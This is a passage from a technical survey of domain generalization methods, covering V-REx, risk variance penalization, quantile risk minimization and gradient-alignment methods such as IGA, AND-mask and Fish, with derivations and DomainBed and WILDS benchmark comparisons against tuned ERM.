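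The timing of the penalty matters a great deal. Krueger and colleagues raised its weight sharply after about 100 passes through the data. If the weight goes up too early, the model has not yet learned useful features, and the easiest way to equalize the risks is to output a constant. If it goes up too late, the network has begun to memorize the training images, so the losses and their variance are all close to zero and the penalty has little effect. On Colored MNIST, ERM alone eventually drives the V-REx penalty to near zero in this way. Sagawa and colleagues had the same problem with group DRO, since a large network that fits every training example has no worst group left to improve. Early stopping or stronger weight decay raised their worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on three tasks.

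Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, later measured how much the initial weights matter. In their version of the Colored MNIST experiment, V-REx reached 55.2% from random weights and 71.6% after some initial training with ERM. IRM rose from 52.5% to 69.7%, and ERM alone scored 27.9%. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the penalty when the gap between training and validation accuracy starts to grow. This requires no test data, but they tested the rule only on Colored MNIST, the same dataset on which they found it.

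Krueger and colleagues also built three variants of Colored MNIST in which the inputs change between domains as well as the relation between colour and label. One varies the share of low digits (0 to 4), another varies which digits are common within each class, and the third splits red and green into two shades each and varies their frequency. With the IRM hyperparameters, V-REx beat IRM on all three. To check that these settings had not put IRM at a disadvantage, they then drew 340 random hyperparameter combinations for each level of imbalance and counted how many did better than chance at test.

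When the training domains overlapped least, no IRM run succeeded. V-REx succeeded in 4.4% of runs with class imbalance, 23.7% with digit imbalance and 2.0% with colour imbalance. This supports the claim that V-REx can tolerate changes in the inputs that cause IRM to fail. But most V-REx settings also failed, and the search identified the successful ones by their accuracy on the test domain.

The control experiments are a fairer test of tuning. Krueger and colleagues used simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The agent observed the state with added noise, plus a noise-free copy of one or two state variables, multiplied by 1 in one training domain, 2 in the other and 3 at test. The copy predicts rewards better than the noisy state does, but its relation to the reward changes with the multiplier. They chose the hyperparameters on a task of swinging up a pole and applied them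 to a walking task and a finger-spinning task. Over 10 runs each, V-REx did better than both IRM and ERM. The shift is still artificial, because the domains differ by a known multiplier.

V-REx improved little on ERM when the data had no deliberately added spurious feature. Krueger and colleagues used 37 financial indicators to predict whether a company's value would rise in the following year, treating each year from 2014 to 2018 as a domain. Average accuracy over 20 ways of splitting the years was 54.6% for ERM, 55.3% for IRM and 55.5% for V-REx, with standard deviations of about 5 points. V-REx also performed about as well as ERM on the DomainBed image datasets.

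*Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics* (Yuan, Park and Lejeune, 2022) compared ERM with IRM, REx and IGA on regression problems, such as predicting how much energy a block of uneven stiffness stores when stretched. The three penalty methods did better than ERM in most cases, but Yuan and colleagues still saw a need for more robust methods. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) adapts the V-REx objective to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The domains are the retrieval conditions, in which the model receives the correct documents, the top search results or noisy documents.

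### Variance against standard deviation

A stripped-down version of Colored MNIST shows how V-REx acts on a spurious feature as its weight increases. Let the only input be colour, $x=\pm1$, with label $y=\pm1$, prediction $bx$ and loss $\tfrac12(y-bx)^2$. The risk is $R_e=\tfrac12-c_eb+\tfrac12b^2$, where $c_e=\mathbb E[xy]$ is 0.6 in one domain and 0.8 in the other. The variance of the two risks is $0.01b^2$. Minimizing the average risk plus $\lambda$ times this variance gives

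$$b=\frac{0.7}{1+0.02\lambda}$$

The coefficient is 0.7 under ERM, 0.23 at $\lambda=100$ and 0.03 at $\lambda=1000$. It never reaches zero because the variance is almost flat near $b=0$, so the penalty has less and less effect as the coefficient shrinks.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, show that this gradual shrinkage holds more generally. They analyse small models in which each feature's coefficient is the product of two weights. Near zero, the V-REx penalty is of fourth order in those weights, while the terms that decide whether a feature is learned at all are of second order. V-REx can therefore shrink a learned spurious feature but can't remove it at any finite strength. Their experiments with these models and with small ReLU networks showed the same, while group DRO reduced the spurious feature at first and then levelled off. The penalties were less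 selective with small samples, as models lost the stable features at weaker penalties with 256 examples per domain than with 8,192.

The shrinkage also depends on the domains being equally hard without the colour feature. If the baseline risk without the feature is $L_e$ instead of ½, the variance gains the term $-2b\,\mathrm{Cov}(L_e,c_e)$. When colour predicts the label better in the harder domain, this term is negative for positive $b$, and using colour can lower the penalty by evening out the risks.

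Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, proposed a small change to V-REx, abbreviated RVP. They replace the variance by the standard deviation $s$ of the risks:

$$\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m R_e+\lambda\, s(R_1,\dots,R_m)$$

In the colour example, the standard deviation is $0.1|b|$, and the best coefficient is $b=0.7-0.1\lambda$ until it reaches exactly zero at $\lambda=7$, where it stays for larger $\lambda$. The two penalties behave differently because the slope of the variance shrinks to zero as the gap closes, while the slope of the standard deviation stays constant.

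The standard deviation also has a direct reading as a worst case. Start from equal weights $1/m$ on the domains and let an adversary change them, subject to a limit $\sqrt{\rho}/m$ on the length of the change. The weights may become negative but must still sum to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest weighted risk the adversary can reach is

$$\bar R+\sqrt{\rho/m}\;s(R_1,\dots,R_m)$$

which is the RVP objective with $\lambda=\sqrt{\rho/m}$. With two domains it coincides with MM-REx, where $\lambda=1-2\lambda_{\min}$. The value $\lambda=7$ in the colour example corresponds to $\lambda_{\min}=-3$ and to weights of 4 and −3. Since $4(0.6)-3(0.8)=0$, these weights extrapolate to the domain where colour says nothing about the label.

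Xie and colleagues describe RVP and MM-REx as equivalent for more domains too, but this means only that for a fixed model, some $\lambda$ makes the two objectives equal. That $\lambda$ can differ between models. For group DRO, which is MM-REx with $\lambda_{\min}=0$, the matching $\lambda$ is 1.41 when the risks are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and 0.71 when they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5.

They also give a rule for choosing the penalty weight. If the training domains are random draws from a larger population of domains, then for a fixed model the RVP objective exceeds the average risk over that population with a probability of about $P(Z\le\sqrt m\,\lambda)$, where $m$ is the number of training domains and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. For a probability of 97.5% with three training domains, $\lambda=1.96/\sqrt3=1.13$. The rule needs no test data, which is unusual among these methods. However, it applies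 a large-sample approximation to only three domains, and it bounds the average risk over all domains rather than the risk in the next one.

Xie and colleagues tested RVP with $\lambda=1.13$ on PACS, whose four domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They recorded accuracy on the worst of the four domains. RVP gained between 0.3 and 1.4 points over ERM, depending on the domain left out, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 2.4 points over 10 runs. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, it gained up to half a point on three domains and lost 0.3 points on the fourth. They reported the best result at any point in training, which amounts to using the test domain to select the model.

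A Colored MNIST experiment by Xie and colleagues shows why risks must be low as well as equal. They held both training risks at about 0.5 and then raised them together. The best test accuracy was almost the same whether or not shape carried information about the label, so the network had ignored shape. After 100 passes through the data it predicted the label that the colour indicated, and after 200 passes it predicted the opposite label.

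### Minimizing a quantile of the risks

Another way to set the strength of the penalty is to choose how often the model should work. Eastwood and colleagues treat the training and test domains as random draws from one population, so each model has a distribution of risks over domains. Their method, quantile risk minimization, minimizes a chosen quantile $\alpha$ of that distribution. At $\alpha=0.9$, it minimizes the risk level that the model should stay below in 90% of new domains. At $\alpha=0.5$, it minimizes the median risk, and at $\alpha=1$, the worst-case risk.

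The practical algorithm, empirical quantile risk minimization (EQRM), estimates the distribution from the $m$ training risks by placing a small bell curve on each one and adding them up. This smoothing matters for extrapolation. Without it, no estimated quantile could exceed the largest training risk, and $\alpha=1$ would just be group DRO. With it, the right tail extends further, and it extends further when the training risks are more spread out. If one fits a single bell curve to the risks instead, the objective has a simple form:

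$$\bar R+z_\alpha\,\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the sample standard deviation of the risks and $z_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.28 for $\alpha=0.9$ and 2.33 for $\alpha=0.99$. This is the RVP objective, apart from dividing by $m-1$ rather than $m$ in the variance. The rule for the weight differs because the target does. RVP's rule divides by $\sqrt m$ since it bounds an average over domains, whereas EQRM aims at a single new domain.

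A fixed $\alpha$ corresponds to a V-REx weight $\beta$ that changes during training, because the two penalties are equal when $\beta=m z_\alpha/\hat\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ changes. With $\alpha=0.9$, $\beta$ is about 18 for risks of 0.2 and 0.4, and about 180 for risks of 0.29 and 0.31. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weight on $\hat\sigma$ grows without bound, and the model approaches the one with the lowest risk among those with equal risks across training domains, if such a model exists.

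Eastwood and colleagues also prove a more general version of Theorem 1. It requires only the label to follow a linear equation, and it doesn't need three interventions on every input. Instead, they assume that a system of quadratic conditions has only one solution, meaning that no linear predictor other than the true one has equal risks across domains that are as low as the true predictor's. This is close to assuming the conclusion, but it helps show which data are sufficient. For example, interventions on the effects of the label can be enough if the other inputs vary sufficiently. The theorem still requires the true predictor to have equal risk in every domain, so it doesn't cover label noise that changes between domains.

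On Colored MNIST, EQRM reached 53.4% accuracy from random weights and 71.4% after initial training with ERM, about the same as V-REx. Tests with many domains are more informative. The iWildCam dataset from WILDS contains camera-trap photographs of 182 animal species, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The table shows the distribution of loss over the test cameras, where lower is better.

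| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

EQRM with $\alpha=0.9$ had the lowest loss at the 90% quantile, and $\alpha=0.99$ had the lowest loss on the worst camera, as intended. The mean loss also improved, which the objective doesn't guarantee. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test cameras may be harder than randomly drawn ones. On OGB-MolPCBA, a molecule dataset with more than 40,000 small training domains and as many test domains, ERM had the lowest mean loss (0.051, against 0.053 for EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$), but EQRM cut the loss on the worst domain from 16.0 to 7.2.

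With few domains, $\alpha$ is no longer a probability and only sets how strict the penalty is. On the five DomainBed datasets, which have four or six domains each, EQRM averaged 64.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 64.6% for CORAL. Even with many domains, the probability is right only if the training domains are sampled in the same way as future ones. Eastwood and colleagues give the example of training on data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals and deploying the model in all US hospitals. They acknowledge that domains are rarely chosen this way in practice.

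## The first controlled comparisons with tuned ERM, 2020

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of domain generalization methods, and nobody could tell from the papers which worked best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected the published scores of more than thirty of them, and average accuracy on PACS ranged from 69.2% to 87.8%. The published score for V-REx was 71.1%, but it reached 84.9% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained it in their own set-up. The change of set-up raised the score by almost 14 points, far more than most of the differences they measured between methods under equal conditions.

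Part of the spread came from the networks. Some papers used the 18-layer image network ResNet-18, and others used the 50-layer ResNet-50. Plain ERM scores 79.1% on PACS with the smaller network and 85.5% with the larger one. Researchers also differed in how thoroughly they tuned and in how they prepared the data. The usual Rotated MNIST, for example, consisted of the same 1,000 digits turned to several angles, so a model had seen every test digit at another angle in training. Some papers did not explain how they chose hyperparameters, so they may have used the test domain.

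### The DomainBed protocol

DomainBed runs every method through the same code, with the same networks, data and tuning budget. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released the first results in July 2020, for nine algorithms that did not yet include V-REx. The version they published at a 2021 conference has 14 algorithms and is the source of the scores below, except where an earlier date appears. It uses seven image datasets:

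| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% or 10% of cases | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | four photo collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007) | 10,729 | 5 |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product pictures, real photos | 15,588 | 65 |
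| Terra Incognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

Each domain serves once as the test domain while the model trains on all the others, and a dataset's score is the average over its test domains. The model is a small convolutional network for the two MNIST datasets and a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs for the other five. Training adjusts all the ResNet-50's weights except those of the batch normalization layers, which rescale activations using batch statistics. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz froze these layers because batches from different domains have different statistics. They also randomly cropped the training photographs, flipped them, changed their colours and sometimes removed the colour.

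For every algorithm and test domain, they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and trained a model with each. Each combination included ordinary settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, and settings specific to the method. For V-REx, the specific settings were the penalty weight, drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100,000, and the number of warm-up steps, from 1 to 10,000. They held back 20% of each domain's images for choosing among the 20 models. They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameter draws, initial weights and data splits, and trained 58,000 models in total.

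DomainBed reports every result under three rules for choosing among the 20 models:

- **Training-domain selection** takes the model with the highest accuracy on the held-back images of the training domains, pooled together. This is sensible if the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out selection** trains several models with each combination, each without one of the training domains, and scores each model on the domain it missed. The combination with the best average wins, and a model trained with it on all training domains goes to the test. This suits a situation in which training and test domains all come from one larger population of domains.
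- **Test-domain selection** takes the model with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and reject it as a way of benchmarking. To limit the advantage, they looked only at the final state of each model, without early stopping. The resulting scores can be too high because the rule uses test data, or too low because it considers fewer candidates.

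Choosing hyperparameters therefore requires an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains, as does every penalty in this family. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless whoever proposes it also specifies how to select its hyperparameters.

### Average scores and the headline result

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven datasets.

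| Method | Training-domain selection | Leave-one-domain-out selection | Test-domain selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that their tuned ERM averaged 81.9% over four datasets, against 81.6% for the best previously published result on each dataset. On PACS alone, though, the best published score (87.8%) was higher than ERM's 85.5%. They also concluded that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under equal conditions. This holds for training-domain and test-domain model selection, but CORAL is 1.8 points ahead in their leave-one-domain-out results. They advised practitioners to use ERM or CORAL.

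ERM's score ranged from 63.2% to 68.7% depending on the selection rule, a difference of 5.5 points, which is several times CORAL's lead under any one rule. A paper that tuned its new method on the test domain and its ERM baseline on the training domains could have reported a two-point gain even if the new method were identical to ERM.

### Where the methods differ

The averages hide large differences between datasets. Under training-domain selection, accuracy and standard error in percent were:

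| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | V-REx | IRM | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.5 ± 0.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.0 ± 0.1 | 97.9 ± 0.1 | 97.7 ± 0.1 | 97.9 ± 0.0 |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.8 ± 0.6 | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 78.5 ± 0.5 | 77.5 ± 0.9 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 86.2 ± 0.3 | 84.9 ± 0.6 | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 84.6 ± 0.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 64.3 ± 2.2 | 66.3 ± 0.1 |
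| Terra Incognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.6 ± 1.0 | 46.4 ± 0.6 | 47.6 ± 0.8 | 42.2 ± 1.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 41.5 ± 0.1 | 33.6 ± 2.9 | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 23.4 ± 9.5 |

CORAL's largest gain is on OfficeHome, where it beats ERM on all four test domains, by 0.7 points on product pictures and by 4.0 on art. Its overall lead on the dataset is 2.2 points under training-domain selection, 2.8 under leave-one-domain-out selection and 2.0 under test-domain selection. On PACS the result depends on the selection rule. CORAL leads by 0.7 points in the table above but trails by 0.4 under leave-one-domain-out selection.

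The standard errors equal the standard deviation of the three repetitions divided by √3. Because each repetition drew new hyperparameters, they include chance variation from the hyperparameter search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM in a t-test. The OfficeHome gap is about five times its own standard error of 0.4, but with only three repetitions per method, chance produces a gap of that relative size in about one comparison out of 150, and DomainBed includes 91 comparisons with ERM (13 methods on seven datasets). In the July 2020 run, CORAL's lead on OfficeHome was 1.1 points (68.6% against 67.5%). A real gain of one or two points on this dataset seems likely, but the DomainBed results give little reason to expect one elsewhere.

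V-REx trailed ERM because of DomainNet, where it scored 33.6% against ERM's 40.9%. Averaged over the other six datasets, the two methods were 0.1 points apart. V-REx fell further behind on DomainNet under test-domain selection, to 30.1%, and IRM dropped from 33.9% to 28.0%, even though this rule uses test images. One explanation is that both methods apply the penalty at full strength after a warm-up. Training-domain selection can pick an early checkpoint, before the penalty does much damage, whereas test-domain selection uses only the final model. The search range probably also contributed, because a third of the random draws give V-REx a penalty weight above 1,000.

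MMD had the lowest score on DomainNet and the largest standard error, 9.5 points. That error would be consistent with two repetitions near 33% and one near 4%, in which training would have failed almost completely. In the July 2020 run, MMD had scored 39.4%, with a standard error of 0.8.

### Colored MNIST under three selection rules

With training-domain selection, all methods in the table above score about 52% on Colored MNIST, but this is an average over three test domains with very different results. When the test domain is the 80% or the 90% domain, colour is unreliable in training because it mostly agrees with the label in one training domain and mostly disagrees in the other. ERM then reaches 72% or 73%, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone. When the test domain is the 10% domain, colour looks reliable in training, and ERM and V-REx both score about 10%.

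V-REx scores 10% there because the selection rule favours models that rely on colour, which V-REx was designed to avoid. Colour predicts the label better than shape does on held-back images from the training domains, so the rule picks whichever of the 20 models relies on colour most, even if some of the others learned to ignore it.

Test-domain selection reverses the preference, and on the 10% domain V-REx scores 55.2% and IRM 58.5%, compared with 28.7% for ERM and 31.1% for CORAL. This domain accounts for nearly all of V-REx's 9.2-point lead over ERM in the Colored MNIST average (67.0% against 57.8%).

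Leave-one-domain-out selection needs no test images, but it fails to pick out the models that rely less on colour. There are only two training domains, so holding one out leaves a single domain to train on. The variance of a single risk is zero, so during selection V-REx is identical to ERM whatever the penalty weight, and the results can't be used to choose that weight. Under this rule ERM averaged 36.7% accuracy and V-REx 36.9%, both well below the 50% of random guessing.

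### V-REx in its inventors' hands

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on the four DomainBed datasets that required the least compute, using training-domain selection, and copied the ERM scores from the July 2020 release. The table shows their figures beside the later DomainBed scores, in percent.

| Dataset | ERM, July 2020 | V-REx, Krueger and colleagues | ERM, 2021 | V-REx, 2021 |
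|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 52.1 | 51.5 | 51.8 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 84.9 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 | 66.7 | 66.5 | 66.4 |

In both comparisons, V-REx averages within 0.1 points of ERM over these four datasets. The choice of datasets matters more than who ran the experiment, because the four that take the least compute do not include DomainNet, and this table therefore does not show that V-REx can do much worse than ERM. Copied baselines also add uncertainty. ERM's score on OfficeHome fell by one point between the two DomainBed releases, which is as large as the margin that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used to describe the whole field.

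### WILDS and shifts from real applications

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that their own datasets were realistic. They pointed out that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to label a few, and they suggested medical images from different hospitals as a better test. *WILDS*, a benchmark of that kind, appeared in December 2020. It collects data from applications in which models encounter new domains, such as hospitals, wildlife cameras and satellite images from later years. The first release had seven datasets (Synced, 2020), and the version published in 2021 has ten.

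WILDS includes a dataset only if the shift clearly hurts ERM. In Camelyon17, the task is to recognize tumour tissue in microscope images from five hospitals. ERM classifies 93.2% correctly on new images from the hospitals it trained on and 70.3% on images from a new hospital. Comparing these two numbers can mislead if the new domain is simply harder. For several datasets, WILDS therefore also reports the test-domain performance of a model trained on a mixture of training and test domains. On satellite images of land use (FMoW), the model trained on the mixture reached 48.6% accuracy in its worst region, against 32.3% for a model trained only on earlier years, so most of the loss comes from the shift.

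WILDS replaces DomainBed's rotation of test domains with one fixed split of each dataset into training, validation and test domains. In iWildCam, the wildlife camera dataset, these are three groups of different cameras. WILDS uses the validation domains to choose hyperparameters, including the penalty weights of CORAL and IRM, and to decide when to stop training. Because the validation domains differ from the training domains, this procedure favours models that transfer to new domains, and it uses no test data. It requires extra labelled domains that the model never trains on.

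The metric also differs by dataset. iWildCam uses macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and averages the result over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments, uses the lowest accuracy on any group of comments, with groups defined by the label and the demographic identity a comment mentions. PovertyMap uses the lower of the urban and rural correlations between predicted and measured wealth. Higher is better in every row.

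| Dataset | Domains | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | wildlife cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | hospitals | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | batches of cell experiments | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | molecular scaffolds | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | sessions of photographing wheat fields | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
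| CivilComments | demographic identities mentioned | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | years and world regions | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | countries, urban or rural | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | writers of product reviews | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | code repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

ERM has the best score on eight of the ten datasets. CORAL leads by 1.8 points on iWildCam, with standard deviations of 1.3 for ERM and 0.1 for CORAL. CivilComments is the only dataset where the other methods clearly beat ERM, and it isn't a domain generalization problem, because all the demographic groups occur in the training data. The researchers attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM there to the implementation used in the study, which shows the model more examples from the minority groups, rather than to their penalties.

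Some of CORAL's losses to ERM are hard to interpret. On Camelyon17 it trails ERM by 10.8 points, but the standard deviations between runs are 6.4 for ERM and 7.7 for CORAL. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference would be 5.8 points, so the gap could be partly chance. WILDS reports standard deviations where DomainBed reports standard errors, so its results look noisier than they would if it also reported standard errors.

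On OGB-MolPCBA, CORAL scored 9.3 points below ERM, a gap far larger than the standard deviations, which were 0.5 or less. Each domain is a group of molecules with the same core structure, and the groups average fewer than four molecules. A covariance matrix estimated from so few examples is mostly noise, which may be why matching these matrices did harm. CORAL with a weight of zero is ERM, so a loss this large also means that the tuning did not try small enough weights or that the implementation differed from ERM in some other way.

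In DomainBed, choosing hyperparameters on held-out domains gave lower test accuracy than choosing them on the training domains, whereas WILDS found held-out domains at least as good for its baselines. WILDS suggests that the number of domains may explain the difference, since most of its datasets have many domains, while DomainBed's have a few that can be as different as cartoons and photographs. The selection procedures also differ. DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out rule evaluates hyperparameters with models trained on fewer domains than the final model, while WILDS uses the same training set throughout.

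The WILDS baselines were not fully tuned. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) found that minor changes to the training hyperparameters raised the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW. It also found only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on iWildCam, which makes it hard to tell whether a change to a method has helped.

### The WILDS leaderboard since 2021

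The public WILDS leaderboard accepted new methods from the start. In 2021 Stanford AI Lab reported that the gradient-matching method Fish led on several datasets. Version 2.0 of the benchmark added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets, but *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* found that methods using these data had limited success. According to the WILDS home page, the labelled data and measures did not change, so old and new scores remain comparable. When Ecosyste.ms, which tracks software repositories, checked the WILDS code in spring 2025, the last recorded change was from January 2024.

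Since then, the highest scores have come from larger pretrained networks rather than from penalties. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a list of published scores separate from the official leaderboard, has entries dated 2022 and 2023. FLYP, a method for fine-tuning models pretrained on images paired with text, leads with a macro F1 of 46.0, using a large vision transformer. Model Soups, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned models, has 43.3, and plain ERM with a large vision transformer has 41.4. Two combinations of CORAL with other techniques reach 34.6 and 33.9, and one group's rerun of ERM reached 33.3. ERM with the large transformer is 8.1 points above that rerun, and the better CORAL combination is 1.3 points above it. The entries do not all use the same network or training data, so the list cannot show how much CORAL would add to a large transformer.

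## Aligning average gradients: IGA, AND-mask and Fish, 2020 to 2021

CORAL compares the features of different domains and V-REx compares their risks, and neither had reliably beaten tuned ERM by 2021. Three groups of researchers meanwhile turned to the domain gradients, $g_e=\nabla R_e(\theta)$, which show how each domain would change the network's weights. Suppose the network takes a small step of size $\alpha$ against the gradient of domain 1. The risk in domain 2 then changes by about

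$$-\alpha\; g_1\cdot g_2$$

If this inner product is positive, the step lowers the risk in both domains. If it is negative, the step lowers the risk in domain 1 but raises it in domain 2, so it probably fits something specific to domain 1, such as the background behind one camera. ERM follows the average of the domain gradients, which hides such conflicts.

### IGA: penalizing the variance of the gradients

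Koyama and Yamaguchi proposed inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA) in 2020. It uses the variance of the domain gradients as the penalty:

$$\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m R_e+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m\|g_e-\bar g\|^2$$

Here $\bar g$ is the mean gradient. With two domains the penalty is proportional to $\|g_1-g_2\|^2$.

A linear version of Colored MNIST shows how it works. Code shape $s$, colour $c$ and label $y$ as ±1, and let the model predict $as+bc$ with loss $\tfrac12(y-as-bc)^2$. The average of $sy$ is 0.5 in both training domains, and the average of $cy$ is 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other. Working out the two gradients gives

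$$\|g_1-g_2\|^2=0.01\,b^2+0.01\,(2-a)^2$$

ERM settles at $a=0.29$ and $b=0.60$, so it relies mostly on colour. Adding this squared difference with a weight of 100 moves the solution to $a=1.49$ and $b=0.06$, and the model then classifies by shape. But the penalty also makes the shape coefficient $a$ too large. It should be 0.5 for a model that uses shape alone, and at 1.49 the squared error is higher than if the model always predicted 0.

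IGA is slow to train because its penalty contains gradients, so gradient descent on it requires second derivatives. For two domains, the gradient of the penalty is $2(H_1-H_2)(g_1-g_2)$. The Hessian $H_e$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R_e$ and describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Ramé and colleagues estimate that training with IGA takes about $m+1$ times as long as ERM.

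They also ran IGA on two DomainBed datasets, using test-domain selection. On OfficeHome it scored 56.9%, compared with 66.4% for ERM. When they applied the penalty only to the head, the score rose to 67.2%. They argue that the early layers have to adapt to pixel differences between, say, clipart and photographs, so forcing those layers to have equal gradients prevents them from learning. Under training-domain selection, the head-only version's lead over ERM shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3 points.

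On Colored MNIST, IGA scored 58.0% and ERM 57.8%. The head-only version reached 65.2% after Ramé and colleagues added a warm-up period and averaged each domain's gradients over many batches. Most of that gain came from the 10% domain, where accuracy rose from ERM's 28.7% to 50.0%. Gradients from single small batches are probably too noisy to show a difference as small as 80% versus 90%.

### AND-mask: updating only where the signs agree

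Parascandolo and colleagues changed the update rule instead of adding a penalty. They wanted to avoid "patchwork" solutions that combine a different strategy for each domain. Such a solution can have low risk in every domain, yet a small change in the weights can raise the risk much more in one domain than in another. Suppose a weight is optimal in both domains, but the risk rises 100 times as steeply around it in domain B as in domain A. Moving the weight far enough to add 0.01 to the risk in A then adds 1 to the risk in B. Their inconsistency score measures this kind of difference between domains.

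AND-mask compares the signs of the domain gradients separately for each weight. If enough of them have the same sign, the weight gets its usual update. Otherwise, the mask sets the update to zero. For example, if two domains have gradients of 0.3 and 0.1 for one weight and −0.9 and 0.1 for another, ERM averages these to 0.2 and −0.4 and changes the second weight twice as much as the first, while AND-mask changes only the first.

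The weakness of this rule is clear when colour is the only input and the gradients are $b-0.6$ and $b-0.8$. If $b$ starts at zero, both gradients are negative and training raises $b$ to 0.6. The signs then differ and training stops, although ERM would continue to 0.7. If $b$ starts at 1, it falls to 0.8 and stops there. The interval between 0.6 and 0.8 is what Shahtalebi and colleagues call a dead zone, where the model can get stuck. AND-mask also doesn't remove colour from the model. Both training domains favour a positive coefficient for colour and differ only in its size, so the mask blocks updates only when $b$ is between 0.6 and 0.8.

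Shahtalebi and colleagues proposed SAND-mask (smoothed AND-mask) in 2021 to address these problems. It replaces the all-or-nothing mask with a gradual one and uses the sizes of the gradients as well as their signs.

### Fish: maximizing the inner product

Fish comes from a 2021 preprint by Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*. They call their objective inter-domain gradient matching, and it subtracts the mean inner product of the domain gradients from the average risk:

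$$L(\theta)=\bar R-\gamma P,\qquad P=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} g_i\cdot g_j$$

The weight $\gamma$ corresponds to $\lambda$ in the other methods. The IGA penalty is related to the inner product by $\|g_1-g_2\|^2=\|g_1\|^2+\|g_2\|^2-2\,g_1\cdot g_2$. IGA also favors short gradients, whereas long gradients that point the same way lower the inner-product objective.

This can make training unstable. In the linear Colored MNIST model, $\gamma=0.25$ gives $a=0.30$ and $b=0.60$, almost the same as ERM. Above $\gamma\approx0.37$ the objective has no minimum, because training can keep lowering it by making the predictions larger, which lengthens both gradients. Shi and colleagues avoided this by normalizing the inner product, so that it depends only on the angle between the gradients.

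The number of pairs is not a problem, because the sum over pairs follows from $\|\sum_i g_i\|^2-\sum_i\|g_i\|^2$ without computing each pair. The cost comes from the gradient of each inner product:

$$\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)=H_1g_2+H_2g_1$$

This again requires second derivatives. Shi and colleagues tried to train an 18-layer ResNet this way on VLCS with a batch size of 32, but it didn't fit into their graphics card's 32 GB of memory.

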